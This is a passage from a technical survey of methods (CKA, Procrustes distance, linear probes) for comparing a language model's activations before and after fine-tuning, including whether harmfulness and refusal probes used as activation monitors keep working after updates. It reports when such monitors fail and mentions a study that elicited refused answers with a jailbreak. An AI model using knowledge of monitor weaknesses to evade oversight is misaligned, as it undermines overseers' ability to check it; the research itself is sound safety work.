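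How much this matters depends on which tokens supply the rows:

- If every token is a row, the first tokens of all the prompts form a group of almost identical, enormous vectors. Both the ordinary and the debiased score then mostly confirm that the two models treat first tokens differently from other tokens.
- If each row is an average over a prompt's tokens, the extreme vector shrinks with the length of the prompt. A first token 1,000 times the typical length adds 20 typical lengths to the average of a 50-token prompt and 10 to that of a 100-token prompt. The largest pattern in both models is then prompt length.
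- If each row is the last token, the first token does no direct harm. Many chat templates end in a newline, however, so it is still worth checking the lengths of the vectors.

This casts some doubt on very high published scores. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) compared Mistral-7B's activations on English sentences and their French translations, at tokens that appear in both. The average CKA was 0.9997, which they interpret as real and nearly complete convergence between the languages. A shared extreme token could produce that number by itself. So could the small number of rows, since the chance level for random matrices with ten rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns is 0.998. Their main finding, that averaged cosine similarity rises with text length, does not depend on this score.

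The simplest remedy is to drop the first token, and any other token with an extreme vector, before averaging or stacking. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also removes from both matrices the five dimensions (columns) that vary most on unmodified text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips large values at the 95th percentile and scales every vector to the same length before computing debiased CKA. Scaling limits the influence of any one input, but it also hides changes in vector length, which fine-tuning may have caused.

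Cosine similarity and distance can also mislead. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominated both measures in language models, but weren't the dimensions that mattered to the models' behaviour. They corrected this by standardising each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, it makes sense to use the base model's means and standard deviations for both, because standardising each model separately would erase any change in a dimension's scale.

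### Losses that CKA does not register

A score near 1 can also hide a large loss. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this on BERT, an early transformer language model, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They split a layer's activations into principal components, the independent directions of variation ranked by variance, and deleted them one at a time, starting with the smallest. As they went, they measured how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A good measure of dissimilarity should detect the damage before the probe loses much accuracy.

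A measure counted as detecting the deletion when it gave a distance larger than its typical distance between BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. At the last layer, CKA did not pass this threshold until 97 per cent of the components were deleted. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance passed its own threshold at about 85 per cent deleted, with accuracy at 70 per cent. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the activations, passed its threshold at about 55 per cent deleted, with accuracy at 75 per cent.

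CKA's weighting by squared eigenvalues explains the delay. If $X$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ and only the first $k$ components survive, the score between the full and the reduced version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Suppose the eigenvalues of a layer with 768 columns, the width of this BERT model, fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the first 23 components, or 3 per cent, discards 48 per cent of the variance, yet the CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.987. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.69 of the original norm.

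Small changes of any kind also barely lower the score, because CKA is a cosine and a cosine is flat near its maximum. Adding an unrelated component with 10 per cent of the centred Gram matrix's norm lowers the score by only 0.005. A fall from 1 to 0.995 may therefore deserve attention if repeated fine-tuning runs score much closer to 1 when compared with each other.

The 97 per cent figure does not transfer directly to fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues set a high threshold because models pretrained from different seeds differ far more than a base model and its descendants usually do. CKA might detect the damage earlier if the threshold were based on the spread between repeated fine-tuning runs. Only the ranking of the measures carries over, and it too depends on the test.

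In the wider benchmark, Ding and colleagues took the best performer in each collection of models or layers as a reference and tested whether representations further from it also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and performance difference for most of the language tests, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly.

| What varied | Measure of performance | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
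|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and components deleted | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

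The third row is the closest to the refusal problem. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained model, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Activations on ordinary sentences alone gave some indication of which models would differ on the misleading pairs, but CKA was the weakest of the three measures. No measure was much use on the antonym and numerical tests.

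CKA did best where layer depth varied, and a further test shows why this is a strength. Ding and colleagues took pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds and compared layer 7 of one with every layer of both. According to PWCCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than layers 4 and 7, or 7 and 10, of one network. Procrustes distance could only separate layers that were four or five apart. Random initialisation adds a lot of noise to the small components, so a measure that gives them weight picks up the noise as well as any real loss. CKA largely ignores small components, so it avoids the noise but also misses deletions.

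Robustness to pretraining seeds matters less for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's weights. This favours using Procrustes distance alongside CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which measures how system prompts alter a model's activations, uses both and adds cosine similarity.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

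Two photographs with similar pixel values tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Two networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar without having learned anything in common. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained image network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

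Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity between the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together. They compute a Gram matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs and subtract from each model's Gram matrix the part that $K_0$ predicts:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} (K_0)_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K_0)_{ij}^2}$$

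This is a linear regression with one predictor. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so the method removes them, rescales the result and computes CKA as usual.

In their demonstration, two image networks scrambled with random noise had a first-layer CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version scored only 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, as one would expect. The demonstration used only 20 images, so part of the 0.99 probably comes from sample-size bias. That bias can be large. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports an ordinary CKA of 0.98 between blocks of an untrained GPT-2 Small and a trained GPT-2 Large, and attributes it to the diagonals.

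Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages with English the best represented, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of one task. They expected the representations to change less for languages more like English, which would make CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models higher for those languages. Ordinary CKA instead correlated weakly and negatively with similarity to English, with a rank correlation of −0.231. The corrected score gave 0.717. Each comparison used sentences in its own language, so ordinary CKA mixed differences between the sentence sets with differences between the models.

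The correction helps much less in other settings. When Cui and colleagues used CKA to predict which image networks would differ in accuracy on corrupted pictures, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. They also expect ordinary CKA to lead to similar conclusions to the corrected version when all the comparisons use the same inputs. An analyst with a single refusal dataset can probably skip the regression, provided that the seed baselines use the same prompts. The regression is more useful for comparing a score on harmful requests with a score on Wikipedia text. Applying it to text requires choosing a numerical description of the inputs, and the result will depend on that choice.

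The mix of inputs affects a CKA score even when every comparison uses the same set. According to *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), CKA combines agreement about broad categories with agreement about individual images, and the categories dominate the score whenever the images span many of them. The image models that agreed most had the least capacity, which the paper attributes to their being able to represent little beyond the categories. When it restricted the images to dog breeds, disagreements between architectures appeared. A prompt set that mixes weapons, recipes and tax law can cause the same problem, since two models can agree closely on the topics while differing on which requests within a topic are harmful.

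*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B using grids of similarity scores between their layers. The two models had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers differed on prompts containing instructions. Someone who tested only web text would have concluded that instruction tuning barely changed those layers.

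### Checks before relying on a score

1. Plot the length of every row in both models. Remove first tokens and any other extreme rows, recompute the score, and report it with and without them.
2. Find the share of $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ that belongs to the largest component. If it is above about 90 per cent, the score describes little besides that one pattern, so recompute it without the highest-variance columns.
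3. Use identical prompts for the main comparison and for the seed baselines, and give separate scores for harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary text.
4. Within a mixed set, subtract each topic's average vector in each model and compute CKA on what remains.
5. Report Procrustes distance next to CKA, especially when CKA is close to 1.
6. If the score is low, subtract the averages of the harmful and harmless groups in each model and compute it again. A return to nearly 1 means that the groups moved as blocks. A classifier trained on the base model can then show whether the old boundary between them still works.

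## Training and comparing linear probes across the two models

CKA gives most weight to the patterns with the most variance, whatever they represent. A linear probe tests for one distinction the analyst chooses, such as harmful versus harmless, even if it accounts for little of the variance. The analyst can apply the base model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model or train a new probe on the fine-tuned model, and the two approaches can give very different results.

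### Choosing and splitting the prompts

Every prompt needs a label. Both models can share one set of harmfulness labels, because harmfulness is a property of the prompt. Refusal depends on how a model responds, so each model needs its own refusal labels, and the refusal probes can differ between the models simply because their labels differ.

The wording of a prompt shouldn't reveal its label. XSTest, which supplied the harmless prompts for the refusal rates in the first section, also contains 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the harmless prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?"

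A random split would put prompts of the same type in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by recognising the type. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart. Tsatsos then trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every group had been the test set. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the same principle to probes that tell AI-written German texts from human ones. Laubrock kept each human original on the same side of the split as all the AI texts derived from it, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

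### Fitting the probe

Let $x$ be a prompt's activation vector at one layer. The analyst first standardises each column, using its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. Logistic regression then models the probability that the prompt is harmful as

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and chooses the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ that best fit the training labels, with a penalty for large weights. The probe's score is $w\cdot x+b$. It depends only on how far $x$ lies along the direction of $w$, so moving $x$ at right angles to $w$ changes nothing.

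A difference-of-means probe skips the optimisation and uses

$$w=\bar x_{\text{harmful}}-\bar x_{\text{harmless}}$$

Logistic regression also accounts for how the columns vary together, so it can put large weights on directions in which the activations vary little. That often helps on the model that supplied the training data, but it makes the weights unstable. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, split training sets in half and fitted a probe to each half, using activations from a single model. The cosine between the two difference-of-means directions ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. For probes that corrected for most of the covariance between columns, as lightly penalised logistic regression does, it was only 0.08 to 0.18. Two logistic probes can therefore point in quite different directions even if fine-tuning has not changed the activations, so difference-of-means directions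 are better for measuring rotation.

With 4,096 columns and 400 training prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only scores on held-out prompts are informative.

Picking the layer with the best test score exaggerates the result. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups, fitting difference-of-means probes on six and scoring them on the seventh. Laubrock compared models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network.

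The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. To estimate the AUC's uncertainty, the analyst can resample whole groups of prompts many times, since prompts within a group are not independent, and recompute the AUC each time. Intervals based on the spread between test groups tend to be too narrow because the training sets overlap. Any two of Tsatsos's eight training sets share six groups, so their results are correlated.

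### Transferred and retrained probes

Applying the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model tests whether the old direction still separates the classes, while training a new probe on the fine-tuned model tests whether the property is still linearly decodable there.

An invented example with two-column activations shows how they can disagree. In the base model, harmful prompts average (1, 0) and harmless prompts average (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 around each average in every direction. The probe reads the first column and calls anything above zero harmful. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is $d'=2$. If both groups follow a normal distribution,

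$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Change made by fine-tuning | Transferred probe's AUC | Retrained probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The line between the averages turns by 80° | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| The averages move to a tenth of their former distance | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Every activation moves 1 unit towards the harmful side | 0.92 | 0.92 |

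The transferred probe performs almost equally badly in the second and third rows, but the fine-tuned model has lost most of the distinction only in the third. If fine-tuning had applied the same rotation to all the activations in the second row, CKA would be 1 even though the transferred probe barely worked.

In the last row, the order of the scores stays the same, so neither AUC reveals that the probe now flags 50 per cent of harmless prompts at the old threshold, up from 16 per cent. An analyst who plans to use the probe as a filter should therefore also report its false-alarm rate. Standardising the fine-tuned model's activations with their own means, as Laubrock did, removes a uniform shift of this kind. Tsatsos kept the base model's means and standard deviations, which tests the whole probe, not just its direction.

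Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, measured a large disagreement in BERT. Their probes predicted what kind of thing a word referred to in context, such as an organisation or a food for "Apple". They then fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech. At layer 11, the old probes' F1 score, which penalises both misses and false detections, fell from 0.835 to 0.072, while retrained probes reached 0.735. Most of the information was still there, but the old probes could no longer read it. (These probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers.)

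### Controls for what the probe itself contributes

A probe may succeed because of the words in the prompt, even if the network's layers added nothing. The simplest check is a classifier trained only on the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, while prompt length alone gave 0.508. Laubrock also tried 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the average of the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. Classifiers that used only words and word pairs separated AI-written from human texts well, so a probe's success on that task is weak evidence that the layers compute anything about authorship.

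Another risk is that the probe memorises its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task and a control task. Their main real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve the control task only by identifying words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

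| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real task and far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Stronger weight penalties and smaller training sets could also help, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

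Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on this version and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, so probes on the untrained version evidently relied more on recognising individual words.

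Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and rewards memorisation. They also argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. That follows if the question is whether the information is there at all. However, Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. Such a probe would find no difference between the two models being compared. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing a limit on probe size by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit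 the labels to someone who has the activations. This total reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to build a control task for whole sentences. A prompt usually appears only once, so a probe that memorised its random label would gain nothing on held-out prompts, and its AUC should be near 0.5. Shuffled labels can still help detect leaks between the training and test sets, and Laubrock shuffled them within groups for this purpose. Shuffling can also control for a known confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation out of a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer. Copying worked more often from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well just by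 detecting position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position preserved the link between position and label but removed any other link between activation and label. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. An analyst who suspects that prompt length explains a harmfulness probe's score could shuffle labels among prompts of similar length.

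### A rotated direction and a working probe

Tsatsos used this procedure to test whether probes for harmful requests still work after heavy fine-tuning. He used four base models and two fine-tuned versions of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. All the models received the prompts as plain text without a chat template.

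He also measured how far fine-tuning had rotated the safety direction, which is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe prompts. He scaled each column of both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for that column. Without this scaling, a few columns with very large values dominated the cosine between the two models' directions, and it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the test groups for one model pair.

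| Base model | Base AUC | Successor | Rotation | Transferred AUC | Retrained AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
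| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the transferred probe's AUC differed from its AUC on the base model by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. These results do not rule out a modest loss, because the interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that this interval is too narrow.

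The two-column example shows how a direction can rotate this far with little effect on the probe. If the line between the averages turns by 33° and keeps its length, the distance along the old direction falls from 2 to 2 cos 33°, or 1.68, and the transferred probe's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.88. The line also turns by 33° if the averages stay 2 apart in the first column and move 1.3 apart in the second. In that case, the transferred probe still uses only the first column and keeps its AUC of 0.92, while a retrained probe uses both columns and reaches 0.95.

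Tsatsos's results look more like the second case. In all eight comparisons, the retrained probe scored higher than the base model's probe had on the base model, so the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the retrained ones. An analyst who compared a transferred probe only with its score on the base model would miss this gap.

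In both versions of the example, the transferred probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the fine-tuned model, where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models, this rule predicts that the probes keep 82 to 86 per cent of the separation, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent. The rule assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. If they varied three times as much in the second column as in the first, the extra separation there would hardly help a retrained probe, and the transferred probe would keep 98 per cent. Tsatsos treats the excess over the prediction as exploratory because it is based on four averages and the instruction-tuned models did not consistently exceed the prediction.

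The rotation was not specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, and in every family it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction.

It is less clear what the probes had learned to detect. On XSTest they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. Tsatsos also tested them on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. Transfer still worked, with changes of −0.015 to +0.053, but the margin over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these benign prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. A good part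 of what survived fine-tuning may therefore be a direction that tracks whether a prompt sounds dangerous.

### When transferred probes fail

Duan (2026) found larger losses in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. The study trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, then either updated the models with LoRA or compressed their weights to fewer bits. After LoRA, 43 per cent of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 54 per cent when LoRA training ran on a compressed model. Compression alone caused such a loss in about 2 per cent of cases.

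The frequency of large losses varied greatly with the property being probed. Across all the updates, including compression, 57 per cent of probes for personal information had large losses, compared with 36 per cent of probes for harmfulness and only 8 per cent of the probes Duan trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's good results may therefore be partly due to his choice of XSTest. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that refusal training with LoRA on 256 examples lowered the performance of XSTest probes by 8.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The amount of training is evidently a poor predictor of how much a probe will lose, since Tsatsos got his good results on distilled models trained on 800,000 examples.

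Duan also retrained probes in 42 cases, which typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The properties were still decodable, but along different directions. In another repair, which needed no new labels, Duan ran prompts through both models, fitted a map from the updated activations back to the original ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repair recovered at least half of the lost AUC, or brought the AUC back above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

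A transferred probe can lose accuracy because training has changed the property it measures. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents about fictional companies and people. When a probe from the unmodified model was used to separate statements about real and fictional things, its AUC fell from 0.84 before the training to 0.65 after it. The training also made the model more credulous. For example, it gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent. The probe's AUC could have dropped because the direction separating real from fictional rotated, because the model now distinguishes the two less clearly, or both. Retraining the probe on the modified model would help to tell these explanations apart.

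Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied a behaviour closer to the refusal example. They asked questions that instruction-tuned models tend to refuse, such as what a country's average IQ is. Their probes were linear regressions that predicted the base model's numerical answer from its activations on a neutral sentence naming the country. They applied these probes to the instruction-tuned version and compared the predictions with the answers it gave to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass refusals.

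For many attributes of countries and occupations, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the instruction-tuned model. They often did much worse for political figures and made-up names. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned model were often poor there too, so these failures are weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's representations. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Shrivastava and Holtzman reported results from the layer that did best on the held-out data. The results still suggest that a transferred probe can predict an answer that the model has started refusing to give.

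Probe results can also depend on token position. Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers on, the change in the models' answers about authorship transferred with the activations at positions after the text, not with those at the text itself. This fits the earlier finding that a probe for harmfulness kept working at the request after refusals had weakened. An analyst should therefore test probes at both the request and the last position, where the answer forms, since a change in how the model prepares its answer may appear only there.

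### Closer alignment does not mean better transfer

Alpman and Altun's results suggest that a similarity score can't predict whether a probe will transfer. Predicting transfer this way would have been convenient because similarity scores need no labels. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from four families. The models share no axes, so each probe needed a map from one model's activations to the other's. They fitted the maps on 600 neutral sentences. One type of map was a Procrustes rotation, and the others, including ridge regression and neural networks, could also stretch and shrink directions.

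The flexible maps matched activations on held-out neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60, but they were worse at transferring probes. The median AUC over four tasks was 0.81 to 0.85 with the flexible maps and 0.88 with the rotation. The rotation still did better when the researchers used 20,000 sentences.

This happened because the map's fit, like CKA, depends mainly on high-variance directions. A quarter of the directions held 97 per cent of the variance in the neutral text, so a map could fit that text well by getting those directions right and shrinking the rest. Ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter. But a probe trained on maths problems had 40 per cent of its squared weight outside the high-variance quarter, so the better-fitting map shrank directions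 that the probe needed.

The same reasoning favours difference-of-means probes, which put less weight on low-variance directions that may not match between models. They transferred to XSTest with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. However, logistic probes transferred better on one test of prompt injection, in which text in the input is meant to override the model's instructions.

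A base model and its fine-tuned version share the same axes and need no map between them, so these figures do not apply directly. Still, the lack of a close link between similarity and transfer agrees with Tsatsos's results. In the most extreme case, the maths problems, the transferred direction had a cosine of 0.13 with the target model's own direction, but the probe kept about 95 per cent of its AUC above chance.

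## What the two measures have found about fine-tuning

Researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning since at least 2020, first with BERT and later with much larger models. Most of these comparisons found the largest changes in the last few layers and little loss of the information that probes can read. Both findings have exceptions, and the larger changes in the last layers may partly result from how a transformer adds up its layers' outputs.

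### Early results from BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically (dependency parsing).

Merchant and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the base model using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Like CKA, RSA compares two tables of pairwise similarities. They calculated the cosine between the activation vectors of every pair of 5,000 tokens, left out the diagonal, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of cosines. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* describes their study as using CKA, but it used RSA, whose scores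 are on a different scale and can't be compared directly with CKA scores.

On Wikipedia sentences, the lower layers hardly changed in any of the three models. The MNLI model still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model at its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The MNLI and SQuAD models changed more on text from their own tasks than on Wikipedia.

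Retrained probes showed little loss of linguistic information. On eight tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, nearly all the F1 scores changed by less than 3 points. The largest change was a gain of 4.35 points in identifying phrases after fine-tuning on parsing. By comparison, probes on a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than probes on the base model.

Merchant and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with the lower layers frozen. On MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly until they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, it dropped once three or fewer layers were free to change, and on parsing it dropped with fewer layers frozen. Changing a few top layers is therefore enough to learn MNLI, although a model might learn it differently when every layer can change.

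In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how fine-tuning moves the examples of each label. They grouped activations into single-label clusters and measured the distances between clusters. For four of their five tasks, a linear classifier could already separate the labels in BERT's last layer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart.

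Fine-tuning could also push labels together. The table shows what happened to 40 labels for the functions of prepositions when Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on different tasks. The gap is the distance from a label to its nearest neighbour.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels whose gap grew | Average change in gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
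| Preposition role, a related task | 27 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so it makes sense that training on it brought their clusters closer together. The second row also shows that a large change can have little effect on a probe's accuracy. Every gap grew, but accuracy rose by less than 2 points because most examples were already on the right side of the boundary.

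Even in the higher layers, the distances between clusters correlated with the original distances at more than 0.5. In the lower layers the clusters moved only a little, mostly in the same direction, and CKA would not detect much of that shared movement.

### Translation, further training and reinforcement learning

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, found a much sharper change in a larger model. They fine-tuned eight versions of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. Each version translated in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They computed CKA separately for the source text and the translation, averaging the activations over the tokens of each.

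The average CKA between the base model and the fine-tuned models was 0.985 to 0.992 in layers 0 to 11, 0.92 to 0.96 in layers 12 to 27, and 0.64 to 0.74 in layers 28 to 36. The next table gives scores for the translated text in the last three layers, averaged over the four languages.

| Translation into | Fine-tuned model compared with | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian languages | Base model | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
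| Indian languages | Models for the other three languages | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| English | Base model | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| English | Models for the other three languages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The lowest scores between languages were 0.12 for Tamil and 0.10 for Telugu, both at layer 36. On the English source text, the models that translated from English still scored above 0.95 with one another at that layer, so the change was mostly in the text the models were learning to write. Some of the drop may come from how the activations were recorded, since common software saves the last layer's output after a final rescaling step that it does not apply to earlier layers.

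An intervention supports the view that the last layers matter for the output. Gain and colleagues merged the weights of the four models that translate from English into one. The merged model averaged 23.7 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 51.6 for the separate models. Replacing its last five layers with those of the model for the target language raised the score to 36.4, closing 45 per cent of the gap. Replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers closed only 4 per cent.

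A larger change in a model's representations does not necessarily make it better at its task. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama-3-8B further on sentences in which they had swapped words for related ones, such as "coach" for "trainer". For different models, they swapped only nouns, only verbs, only adjectives or all three, and they trained matched controls on repeated copies of the original sentences. The models trained on swapped verbs stayed closest to the base model, with an average last-layer CKA of 0.810, and most often had the largest gains on later classification tasks. The models trained on all three kinds of swap moved furthest, to 0.743, but did not do best on those tasks.

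Across the 48 models in the CKA analysis, those less similar to the base model tended to have higher perplexity on held-out text, meaning worse predictions, and lower loss on the training text. The rank correlation between divergence from the base model and perplexity was 0.35 (p = 0.015), and between divergence and training loss it was −0.38 (p = 0.008). These relationships are weak, accounting for only about 12 and 14 per cent of the variance in the ranks, and may partly reflect differences between the training texts. Models trained on scientific abstracts changed more than the others, with an average CKA of 0.751, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the rest.

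Most of the change came from further training, but without the control models, an analyst might have credited it to the word swaps. Average CKA with the base model fell to 0.796 in the controls and to 0.786 or 0.773 in the models with swapped words, depending on how Iyer and Shani chose the replacements. Probes for a word's part of speech gave a similar result. At the last layer, their accuracy rose by 1.52 points in the controls and by 1.46 or 1.76 points in the other models.

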